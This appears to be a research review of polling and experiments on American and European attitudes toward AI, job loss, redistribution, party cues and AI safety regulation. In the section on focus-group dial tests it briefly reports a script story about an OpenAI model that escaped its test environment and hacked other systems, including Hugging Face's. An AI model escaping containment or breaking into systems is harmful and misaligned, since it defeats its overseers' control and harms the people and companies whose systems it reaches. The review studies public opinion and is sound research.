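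Lall (2025), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, reached a different conclusion using survey data and an experiment in Western Europe. Workers in occupations with high exposure to AI were less supportive of redistribution. They were also more likely to support the mainstream right, and less likely to support left-wing parties or the populist right, which has become more favourable to welfare spending. Lall argues that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. In the insurance example, they expect to pay for the scheme but rarely use it.

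The two studies may be compatible. Haslberger and colleagues tested the effect of using an AI tool for about half an hour, while Lall compared people in different occupations. A lawyer and a cleaner differ in income and education as well as exposure to AI, and researchers can't assign occupations at random. Someone who expects to gain from AI could also want to help others and still resist paying much more tax.

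Lall's result depends on workers continuing to expect gains, and those expectations may be changing. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2026 in which 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, which uses the European Social Survey, finds that exposure to AI and complementarity (how far the technology helps workers instead of replacing them) each matter for demand for redistribution.

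A registered experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), should test this more directly. The researchers planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos in June 2026. The videos explain how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or, for the control group, an unrelated economic theorem. The outcomes include separate measures of support for redistribution and for regulating AI. Before answering questions about taxing capital, some participants also learn that ownership of the assets that may profit from AI is concentrated among wealthier households.

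The registry listed no results in late October 2026. With about 500 people per video, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of around 0.18 standard deviations, but would probably miss an effect as small as most of the effects described above.

### Why don't warnings raise support more?

#### People may think automation is fair

Ladreit asked whether firms are justified in replacing people with robots that do better work at a lower cost. In the control group, 36% said yes, and telling people that automation caused the layoffs raised this share by 4 points. People also thought losing a job to a machine was no more unfair than losing it for an unstated reason.

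Magistro and colleagues found that views about fairness change easily. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who read only about job losses rated the fairness of the company's decision 3.23 on average. The average was 3.68 among people who read a vague account of gains and losses, and 3.37 among those who saw a table with specific numbers. On average, the tables described a company that replaced 100 low-skilled workers with 67 high-skilled ones and cut its prices by about 21%. People who read the vague account probably imagined something better. A politician using the opportunity frame may therefore do better with general promises than with figures.

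Price had the largest effect on fairness ratings. People rated automation 3.52 for fairness when the product became 50% cheaper, compared with 3.19 when the price stayed the same. But support for the eight policies didn't follow these changes in fairness ratings, which counts against fairness as the main explanation.

Warnings about job loss may raise support for redistribution when they use political language. Magistro and colleagues describe a British experiment by Jeffrey (2021) in which a message about automation that used politicised rhetoric made people more likely to see the resulting inequality as unfair, which in turn raised support for redistribution. The article in Ladreit's experiment reported layoffs without blaming anyone. Speeches by politicians such as Bernie Sanders are closer to Jeffrey's message, so experiments with neutral articles may underestimate the effect of such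 speeches.

#### People expect others to lose their jobs

After reading about automation, Ladreit's respondents were more negative about technology's effect on American jobs in general, but not on their own. Battiston and colleagues found the same pattern with a warning from an invented politician, which raised support for redistribution only slightly. Golin and Rauh's results also fit, since the workers who responded most were those who had most underestimated the risk to jobs like theirs.

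However, Haslberger and colleagues found that support for training rose even though people did not feel more at risk themselves. Concern about society as a whole can therefore raise support for some policies, although the evidence that it raises support for cash benefits is weaker.

Distrust of government doesn't seem to be the reason. In Ladreit's experiment, people who trusted the government responded to the automation article much as others did. Those who considered the government very efficient, under 10% of the sample, became less supportive of intervention. Perhaps they thought existing programmes were already enough.

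#### It is unclear who will lose

Earlier automation threatened factory workers, a group politicians could name, but the group that generative AI threatens is less obvious. Even in 2022, Golin and Rauh found that workers under 40 in the top tenth of earners put their chance of losing their job to automation at nearly 50%, while older workers in the same income group put it below 30%.

Workers don't agree on which jobs are most at risk, either. When Golin and Rauh compared the average fear in each detailed occupation with the 2020 survey, the correlation was only 0.35. Some of the mismatch is noise because some occupations had few respondents, but the low correlation suggests that workers have no settled view.

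This uncertainty may not reduce support for redistribution, because if anyone could lose their job, everyone has a reason to want insurance. But people who don't know whether they will lose their jobs are harder to organise than workers at a factory that is about to close. None of these experiments varied how clearly people could tell who would lose their jobs, so this explanation remains untested.

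#### Money may not replace a job

Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, asked whether a guaranteed income could make up for losing work. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. The Indian sample was mostly urban and educated.

Jacobs starts from a simple model. A worker will give up a job only for a guaranteed income of at least

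T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

where M is the salary, N_W is the value of the job's other benefits, such as purpose, company and status, N_NW is how much of these the person would have without the job, and α converts them into money. If a worker earns $60,000 and would lose friendships and purpose worth $5,000 a year, a basic income equal to the salary would leave that worker $5,000 worse off.

The survey asked workers whether they would quit their jobs for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. About half would quit for 80% and about three-quarters for 100%, but one in five refused even 120%. The refusal rate was 16% in Britain, 18% in the United States and Denmark, and 29% in India. Low and high earners refused at almost the same rate.

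Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most in their job:

| What workers value most | Share of classified workers | Median income needed to quit (% of salary) | Refused 120% of salary | Would do paid work or start a business on a basic income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or helping society | 33% | 90% | 23% | 46% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | 39% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 46% |
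| Status | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% |

Workers who valued purpose wanted more money to quit than those who valued pay, as the model predicts. The gap was modest, about 2 to 6 percentage points of salary after controlling for income, occupation and other characteristics. Workers who valued status wanted the least, perhaps because they saw the income as a chance to find a more prestigious job.

Workers may refuse 120% of their salary for reasons other than loving their job. Some may expect large pay rises, although Jacobs found that young workers, who have the most raises ahead of them, accepted the lowest offers. Others may doubt that any government would keep paying for decades.

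Attachment to work probably explains only part of the weak response to warnings, because most workers surveyed said they would take a guaranteed income equal to their salary. But real benefits usually replace much less, and choosing to quit differs from losing a job involuntarily. The survey also didn't measure support for basic income as a policy.

In Britain, surveyed workers who mainly valued pay supported redistribution more than the others did, by about 0.17 standard deviations. This fits the idea that cash appeals less to people who want more than money from work, but it is a correlation in a sample of about 1,500 people. Workers who value meaning may respond better to policies that keep them in work, such as shorter hours or limits on replacing staff.

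#### People blame trade more readily than technology

People in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment responded most strongly when the jobs went abroad. Those who read about trade wanted much more protection from imports, a larger effect than for automation. An import restriction seems to address the problem directly by keeping the factory open, and there is no equally familiar way to protect workers from machines. If the restriction saves some of the jobs, fewer people need benefits.

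Whether people blame machines or foreigners for losing their job affects which party gains, since those who blame foreigners may want tariffs and limits on immigration even if a machine replaced them. Ladreit looked for this pattern among people who said they had lost a job to a robot. In the control group, which didn't know the cause of the layoffs, these people supported limits on immigration 0.42 standard deviations more than others did. Among people who read that automation had caused the layoffs, the gap was 0.16 and not statistically significant.

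Ladreit concludes that mistaken blame partly explains why automation has helped nationalist parties, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The change from 0.42 to 0.16 could be due to chance, judging by the margins of error on the two figures. People also judged for themselves whether a robot had replaced them, and may have been wrong.

Blaming technology instead of foreigners for job loss doesn't necessarily increase support for benefits. Support for redistribution stayed the same when Ladreit named automation as the cause. In the control group, 84% already thought firms should help workers who lose their jobs, and just over 70% thought the government should. Naming automation slightly raised the share who held the government responsible, but the increase could be due to chance.

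People who do blame the technology may prefer to restrict it. Ladreit reports that Wu (2022) found that news of automation raised demand to limit companies' use of new technology. Anelli and colleagues showed people videos of AI doing the viewers' own work, which raised support for a tax on automation but not for traditional redistribution. Democrats who want both a robot tax and higher benefits may therefore gain support only for the tax by warning about job loss.

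### Do Democrats and Republicans respond differently?

Democrats and Republicans disagree about redistribution even without reading a warning. In Ladreit's control group, Democrats' support for financial help for laid-off workers was 0.33 points higher than Republicans' on a five-point scale, and their support for higher taxes on firms was 0.60 points higher. Republicans' support for limits on immigration was one point higher than Democrats'. These figures compare people with similar views on whether inequality is unfair, so they probably understate the raw gaps.

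Naming automation didn't clearly change support for retraining and financial help. Support rose by 0.08 standard deviations among Republicans and fell by 0.06 among Democrats, and the difference between the parties could be due to chance. Wu did find that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to automation in their views on trade and immigration.

In Golin and Rauh's experiment, workers who saw a risk to their jobs at least 50 points higher than they had guessed placed themselves about 0.2 standard deviations further left politically. They were not clearly more likely to support the Democrats, and there were some signs that bad news about their jobs made people less likely to vote.

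No message in the experiments by Ladreit, by Golin and Rauh, or by Magistro and colleagues came from a named party, so the results don't measure the effect of party cues.

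## Do people follow their party's position on AI?

Americans only partly follow their party on AI. Since 2024 a gap has opened between the parties, and Republicans now rate most AI companies higher than Democrats do. Yet most Republicans still want government oversight of the industry, even though President Trump is trying to deregulate it. Experiments on other issues show that many people adopt a position once they learn their leader holds it, but that they also take in arguments against it. Very few researchers have run such experiments on AI policy.

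### Leaders and arguments

Trump's first campaign gave political scientists an unusual chance to separate party loyalty from ideology, because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, including whether to raise the minimum wage. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) used his real statements in a survey experiment. Some people learned that Trump supported the liberal side of a policy, others that he supported the conservative side, and a control group learned nothing about his view.

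Many Republicans followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. The most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. These conservatives moved towards a liberal policy when Trump backed it, which is evidence against the idea that "conservative" describes a set of policy views.

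In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested whether a leader's view also stops people from listening to the other side. Their experiment covered 24 policy issues and more than 4,500 Americans. People read arguments and evidence for a policy, and some of them also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's view often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument had about the same effect whether or not people knew their leader disagreed.

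If that holds for AI, the two effects add up. Suppose a warning about layoffs raises Republican support for a notice rule by 6 points, and news that Trump opposes the rule lowers it by 10. Support would then be 4 points lower among Republicans who hear both than among those who hear neither. A pollster might conclude that the warning had failed, although support would have fallen by 10 points without it.

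In an experiment reported in *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, people read either Democratic or Republican leaders' corrections of false claims about vaccines. The corrections made vaccines seem less harmful only when they came from the reader's own party, and this was equally true of Democrats and Republicans.

The vaccine result doesn't necessarily contradict Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, because they attached the leader's name to the opposing position, while the vaccine researchers attached it to the message itself. A Republican who reads a news story about layoffs and then hears that Trump objects to new rules is in the first situation. One who hears about the layoffs from Bernie Sanders is in the second, and may discount the warning from the start.

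### When do cues matter most?

Earlier research reviewed in *Uncertain Signals* (Ma and Miles, 2025) found that people rely on cues most when they know little about an issue and trust the source. This fits Barber and Pope's finding about low political knowledge. But in the Danish experiment on home care, Slothuus and de Vreese found more party bias among people who knew more about politics. The findings may differ because knowledge has two effects. People who know little about a policy have little besides cues to go on, but people who ignore politics may never learn where their party stands. Unlike a real campaign, an experiment that tells everyone the leader's position removes the second problem.

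So party cues should be strongest on a new issue that few people understand, once the parties have taken clear sides. AI is new, and Battiston and colleagues found that few people know how chatbots work, but the parties' positions are less clear. *How new issues become polarized* describes AI policymaking in the United States from 2017 to 2022 as largely open to both parties. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, some with solid support in both Republican and Democratic states. Opportunities for cooperation have since become rarer.

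Republican leaders still disagree publicly about AI. In September 2026, Trump dismissed the backlash against AI as a Democratic hoax (Stan, 2026: *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). Within days, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news channel MS NOW that they take AI's risks seriously (summarized in Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) found a similar split among the party's candidates. Republican voters who want to follow their party can therefore find prominent Republicans on either side.

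Many Republicans don't seem to know what Trump's position is. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked whether they put safety or innovation first on AI. Among Republicans, 73% said safety and 18% said innovation. When asked which Trump puts first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure.

If 73% of Republicans put safety first and 42% think Trump puts innovation first, between 15% and 42% must hold both views, and so knowingly disagree with him. The rest either agree with what they take to be his priority or don't have a clear idea of it. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was handling his job, but 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Most of the difference came from people who weren't sure about it (42%), while 18% disapproved. The margin of error for Republicans alone is at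 least 5 points either way, which is too small to change these conclusions.

### Four kinds of belief about AI and work

People may also divide by party without any cue, because their beliefs about who gains and loses from AI fit one party better than the other. In November 2023, before Trump's return to office, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians through the polling company YouGov for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They asked whether AI would replace or complement workers, whether it would raise or lower wages and hiring, and how it would affect prices and product quality. They then grouped respondents using latent class analysis.

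Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, names the four groups that came out:

- Complementers think AI makes workers better at their jobs.
- Substituters think it replaces them.
- Skeptics doubt that AI will have the effects that people promise.
- Uncertains don't know what it will do.

The distinction between the last two groups is unclear. The Russell Sage Foundation grant summary *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes Skeptics as people who lack decisive views, which sounds more like uncertainty than doubt. The names of these two groups therefore deserve less weight than the contrast between Complementers and Substituters.

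That contrast predicts which policies people support. Substituters were significantly more likely to favour taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. Borwein and colleagues conclude that people who see AI as a threat prefer delaying job loss to helping workers adjust to it. This matches the experiments in which warnings about technology raised support for restricting it but not for compensating people. Offers of retraining may therefore appeal more to workers who are less worried about AI.

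The beliefs also predicted how people voted. The researchers conclude that these beliefs polarise voters along existing party lines, and they expect politicians to find the divisions easy to exploit. But the Substituters' preferences don't match either American party's programme very well. Democrats are more likely to propose a robot tax, and Republicans to propose limits on immigration. So people can divide by party on AI even if neither party offers everything the most worried group wants.

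The survey can't show whether people's beliefs or their party affiliation came first. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) partly attributes the pattern to voters' tendency to adopt their leaders' views. That may be true, but the survey didn't test it, because the researchers didn't tell participants what any leader thought. The timing suggests that other factors matter too, since in 2023 neither party had a settled message about AI and jobs for voters to adopt.

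The link between these beliefs and party may have changed since 2023, because Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI, though concern isn't the same as believing that AI replaces workers. Magistro plans to ask the questions again in four surveys of 2,000 Americans each over 18 months, which should show whether Republicans and Democrats are changing their beliefs or only their level of concern.

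Citizens' views on AI also differ from politicians'. A Canadian study, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly saw AI as complementing workers and favoured long-term policies. The constituents were more likely to expect AI to replace workers and to want protection from harm in the short term. The gap remained after adjusting for differences between the two groups, such as the kinds of people who go into politics. But few people know what their local councillor thinks about AI, so this is weaker evidence against people following politicians' cues than a similar gap between voters and a president would be.

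### Signs that Americans are sorting by party

The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of companies' reputations, has the clearest evidence of a change since 2024. Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said big technology companies had leaned left for a decade and almost all the AI firms had now shifted to the right.

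Each company's score comes from about 325 people who know the company and rate it on seven dimensions. About a third of them would be Democrats and a third Republicans. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumption, but a plausible one on a 100-point scale), the margin of error is about 5 points for one company's party gap and about 7 for a change in that gap between two years. An 11-point change is larger than that, and the gap widened at several companies at once, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

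The pollster changed its formula in 2026, according to Axios, adding a measure of relevance and dropping growth, innovation, values and good causes. Overall scores under the two formulas differed by only 0.1 points on average, but that doesn't show how the change affected one company's score among members of one party. Dropping "values" could change the score of a company like X a lot.

Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of 1 point. It also ranked 15th, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The Washington Times (2026) reported that early in 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such a strong cue from Trump could lower Anthropic's standing among Republicans, but the poll is a weak test of this. Many respondents may not have heard about the dispute when they rated the company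 between 13 February and 3 March, and the poll has no earlier ratings of Anthropic for comparison.

Separate questions, put to about 2,000 adults in April and again in May, showed smaller gaps between the parties. Over the past year, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI. Among Democrats, 40% expected AI to harm their own careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. The Washington Times wrote that Democrats had almost no favourable view of AI companies left, which is hard to reconcile with more than a third of them feeling better about the technology than a year earlier. Other polls found gaps somewhere in between. In an April survey by Fox News, 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

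Trump's enthusiasm for AI may be reassuring Republicans, as Axios suggests, or putting Democrats off, but the polls would look much the same if something else were driving the parties apart. Young adults lean Democratic, and 42% of Generation Z (roughly, people under 30) expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials. If young people became more afraid of AI for reasons unrelated to politics, Democrats would become more afraid on average. The gap between the parties could also change because some people switch parties. Only surveys that interview the same people repeatedly could separate those who changed their mind about AI from those who changed their party.

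### Republicans who don't follow Trump

Trump's voters are less enthusiastic about deregulation than Trump is. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a survey that spring, only 13% of his 2024 voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out themselves. The second option is very different from the first and close to what many AI companies ask for, so the combined figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of Trump's voters want strict regulation.

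The poll also separated Trump voters who identify with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement from those who don't.

| View among Trump's 2024 voters | MAGA | Non-MAGA |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42% | 51% |
| The administration has done enough to ensure the US leads on AI | 55% | 43% |
| Put safe, well-regulated AI first, even if China develops faster | 42% | 54% |

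Trump's closest followers are nearer to his position on all three questions, as expected if cues matter. But even they split evenly on the last one, with 42% also choosing to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China. That is the White House's main argument, and the question stated it plainly. The differences between the two groups may not come from Trump's message, because people who joined the MAGA movement may have worried less about AI to begin with.

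Trump wants a federal framework to override state AI laws, and 59% of his voters thought the federal government should set the rules, while 24% would leave them to the states. Among Kamala Harris's voters, the figures were 51% and 27%. Trump's dispute over state laws is more with Republican officials, such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, than with Republican voters.

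The race with China seems to bring Republicans closer to Trump. In another Politico poll that September, 63% of Americans said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Many people who worry about AI therefore also accept the argument for going fast, and which position they favor may depend on whether a politician mentions the dangers of AI or the race with China.

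Opinion on data centers, which Trump has promoted aggressively, shows the limits of his influence. In an October 2026 CNBC poll, about 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. But only 29% of them would support a data center within 10 miles of home, and 40% would oppose one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports 24% support among all Republicans and people who lean Republican. Among Democrats, 80% were opposed and 4% in favour.

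People may follow a leader on distant questions such as the pace of AI development and still object to a large building near their home. Similarly, a Republican accountant who agrees with Trump that AI will create jobs overall might change their mind after a layoff at the office, but none of these polls followed people before and after a layoff.

### Experiments with a party's name attached

Measuring how much a party cue changes support for a particular AI rule takes an experiment rather than a poll, one that varies the name on an otherwise identical proposal. Researchers have rarely run such experiments on AI, and none seem to have put a party's name on a proposal about AI and jobs.

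Several studies come close to testing whether people follow their party's position on AI. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI and the environment varied the messenger, but only between a scientist and a journalist. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), researchers told some people that Democratic candidates were using AI deceptively, told others the same about Republican candidates, and gave a control group no information. They then asked about regulation, including an immediate halt to powerful AI. This measures how people react to a party's misconduct, which may be quite different from how they react to its policy. The 1,477 Republican-leaning respondents averaged 3.14 on a scale from 1 (a strong focus on safety) to 7 (a strong focus on innovation), so they leaned toward safety in 2024 too.

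In *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 77% of 750 Republican voters supported Trump negotiating an agreement on AI with China, and about 9% opposed it. Because the question named Trump, some of the support may come from trust in him and some from liking the idea. Asking a randomly chosen half of the sample the same question without his name would have helped separate the two.

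*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a registered trial, won't settle whether people follow their party's position on AI, because no participant learns where a party stands. Its 600 to 800 participants reflect on an economic identity, a cultural identity or neither, and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The registry entry, last updated in September 2026, lists no results. With 600 participants, the trial would also probably miss any difference of less than about 0.28 standard deviations between two groups.

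#### What trade policy can suggest

The closest good evidence comes from research on trade. Like AI, trade promises lower prices and new jobs but puts some people out of work, and *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, draws this parallel directly. Voters also rarely read either trade agreements or AI bills.

Ma and Miles invented a free trade agreement for the United States and randomly varied which parties supported or opposed it. Negative cues, in which a person's own party opposed the agreement or the other party supported it, made people significantly less supportive and more likely to look for information about trade agreements. Positive cues changed very little. The same kinds of cue about taxes and youth employment had no significant effect. Ma and Miles conclude that negative cues on trade make people worry about who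 will lose out, and that the more familiar policies don't provoke this worry.

A European study that they discuss, by Dür and Schlipphak (2021), also found that party cues lower support more easily than they raise it. In Spain and Germany, people's support for a planned trade agreement between the EU and the United States fell when a party they trusted opposed it. It also fell when a party they distrusted took a position, whether for or against.

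If AI works like trade, Trump's enthusiasm for it may put off more Democrats than it wins over Republicans. That would fit the data center poll, where Democrats are nearly united and Republicans are split. A bill to speed up AI resembles a trade agreement because it opens the economy to disruption. But a robot tax promises to limit disruption, so it's much less clear that opposition from party leaders would cause the same worry. Opposition from Republican leaders might even remind Republican workers that they have something to lose.

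### How a party gap can grow while overall support stays the same

In a hypothetical country with two parties of equal size, A and B, 66% of A's supporters and 54% of B's want strict regulation of AI, the same shares as Democrats and Republicans in the 2025 University of Massachusetts poll. Overall support is 60% and the gap between the parties is 12 points. If party A's leaders then endorse a strict law, party B's leaders denounce it, and each side's supporters move 10 points towards their leaders, overall support stays at 60% but the gap grows to 32 points.

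The other rows change the assumptions.

| Scenario | Party A | Party B | Overall | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cue | 66% | 54% | 60% | 12 |
| Opposed cues, each worth 10 points | 76% | 44% | 60% | 32 |
| Only the negative cue works, as in the trade experiments | 66% | 44% | 55% | 22 |
| Opposed cues, plus a warning that adds 6 points in both parties | 82% | 50% | 66% | 32 |
| Both parties' leaders endorse the law | 76% | 64% | 70% | 12 |

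In the third row, the partisan fight lowers support for the law because party B's supporters become less supportive and party A's supporters don't change their views. The fourth row assumes, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found, that people take in an argument and a party cue separately. The warning then raises overall support but doesn't narrow the gap between the parties' supporters.

The overall figure does not change between the first row and the second. But most of a party B senator's supporters would back strict regulation in the first row, and most would not in the second.

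## Does worry about jobs carry over to support for AI safety rules?

Most Americans want the government both to protect workers from AI and to keep advanced AI under control. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether a warning about jobs alone raises support for safety rules such as testing before release. The closest experiments suggest that worry about one danger of AI doesn't usually reduce worry about another. Safety rules also stay popular when pollsters mention competition with China, although several polls are worded in ways that favour the rules.

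### Two opposed expectations

A warning about jobs might lower support for safety rules. Voters who hear mostly about layoffs may come to see AI as an employment problem and look for remedies such as a robot tax or longer unemployment benefits. They may see less need for safety rules, such as requiring tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because those tests would not help a translator who has lost clients.

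The warning might also raise support, if it makes people distrust AI in general. In interviews, the FrameWorks Institute found that Americans tend to think of technology as opposed to humankind, which adds to the fear that AI will replace people at work. The same belief makes AI look more independent of people than it is, so someone who holds it may find it easy to imagine both mass layoffs and a loss of human control. However, the institute also warns that this belief can make it harder for people to understand how AI amplifies human bias.

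### Do stories about extinction distract people?

The best evidence on distraction is about the opposite effect. Critics of warnings about human extinction say these warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific, all American except 1,500 British participants in the second experiment.

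The researchers randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

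The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Whatever they had read, people thought these harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, readers of the headlines rated it 0.11 points higher, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely to be real.

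This doesn't settle what a job-loss warning would do. Most people already expect AI to destroy jobs, so a headline about extinction would have to displace a firmly held worry. Worry about losing control of AI may be weaker, so a job-loss warning might displace it more easily. The group that read about immediate harms is closer to voters who hear about layoffs, but the article's main analysis covers the effects of the extinction headlines. That analysis also covers perceptions of risk, not support for rules, although the second experiment included questions about AI policy.

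Worry about jobs might distract politicians from AI safety even if it doesn't distract voters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and institutions' agendas. A legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose between requiring notice of layoffs and requiring tests of advanced models, even if its voters want both.

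### Starting with jobs and ending with dangerous AI

Some campaigners, including Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), argue that mobilising people around everyday concerns such as jobs and children would create political demand for measures against AI's larger risks. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, so they have an interest in finding messages that work.

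In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average and messages about existential risk did worst. The results don't show which rules people want after reading the messages. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Worry about jobs is therefore a weak basis for a campaign about licensing AI companies.

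Messages about job loss did less well in a British trial. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, describes a randomised experiment from March 2026 in which 3,467 adults read about different harms of AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. Jobs may have come top on the American list partly because it had no messages about the environment. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a petition for AI regulation, though not necessarily because they wanted safety rules.

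The May 2024 study with mock news articles came closer to measuring support for safety rules. People who read about AI's risks agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. That is close to the idea behind testing before release, but jobs were only one of the article's subjects.

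Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to lead people from worry about current problems, such as jobs, to worry about catastrophic risks. In July and August 2026, researchers held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to rate a script as they listened. The script began with jobs, data centers, harm to children and other current problems, then moved on to catastrophic risks. It ended with proposed rules, such as government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

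In the first round, participants supported the rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. But starting with current problems was not enough to make a catastrophe seem plausible. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second-round script replaced these with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants found this story much more persuasive.

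Worry about jobs may not lead to worry about dangerous AI without separate evidence of danger, but people may support safety rules without that second worry. These findings are better treated as hypotheses because the groups were small, everyone heard a one-sided script, and the published summary names no client. Conservatives were warmer towards specific rules than towards "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules properly. A survey with questions only about "regulation" would miss both reactions.

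### What did the FrameWorks Institute's messages change?

The experiments that the FrameWorks Institute published in May 2026 might seem to show which descriptions of AI raise support for public oversight. Its researchers ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, and tested dozens of short texts in three rounds:

- The first round defined AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, sometimes adding that it has no awareness or consciousness. Other versions said that AI "amplifies" society's biases.
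- The second appealed to values such as fairness, rights and justice, or to the responsibility of government or society. Several of these texts called for stricter rules.
- The third described the people behind AI systems, a system rigged by corporations or the wealthy, and AI as an "echo" of bias or power.

None of these texts was about layoffs or catastrophe. The survey asked about policies, including a federal commission to regulate AI and yearly checks for bias, but the effects the institute published concern what people understood about AI. For example, explaining that people work on AI at every stage reduced belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% to 6% compared with no message. The "echo" text improved understanding that biased AI can cause harm by 6.5% when it mentioned the interests of powerful people, and by a statistically insignificant 1.75% when it didn't.

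After hearing AI compared to an amplifier, participants in the institute's interviews suggested more government regulation, but also better training for programmers and media literacy for users. The interviews had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many would have suggested regulation anyway.

The focus groups also give some support to the idea that one concern can displace another. People who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured when told that it isn't conscious, and examples of unfair treatment in policing or health care moved the conversation from existential threats to preventing harm. The institute counts this as a success because it wants people to concentrate on what they can control, but it could be a setback for campaigners who want advanced AI to be tested. The reassurance may also be mistaken, since a system doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. However,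 the change of subject doesn't prove that people had stopped worrying, because a two-hour discussion can cover only so much.

### Does the race with China weaken support?

The main argument against safety rules in American politics is that they would slow domestic companies and let China win. The simplest way to test whether this argument reduces support would be to ask everyone about the same rule and show the argument to a randomly chosen half. None of the surveys below did that, so they measure how many people support rules after hearing an objection, but not how much the objection lowered support.

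The fairest of them is the survey in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. The program surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 and names no outside funder. Everyone read a briefing and arguments for and against five proposals. Experts on both sides had reviewed these materials.

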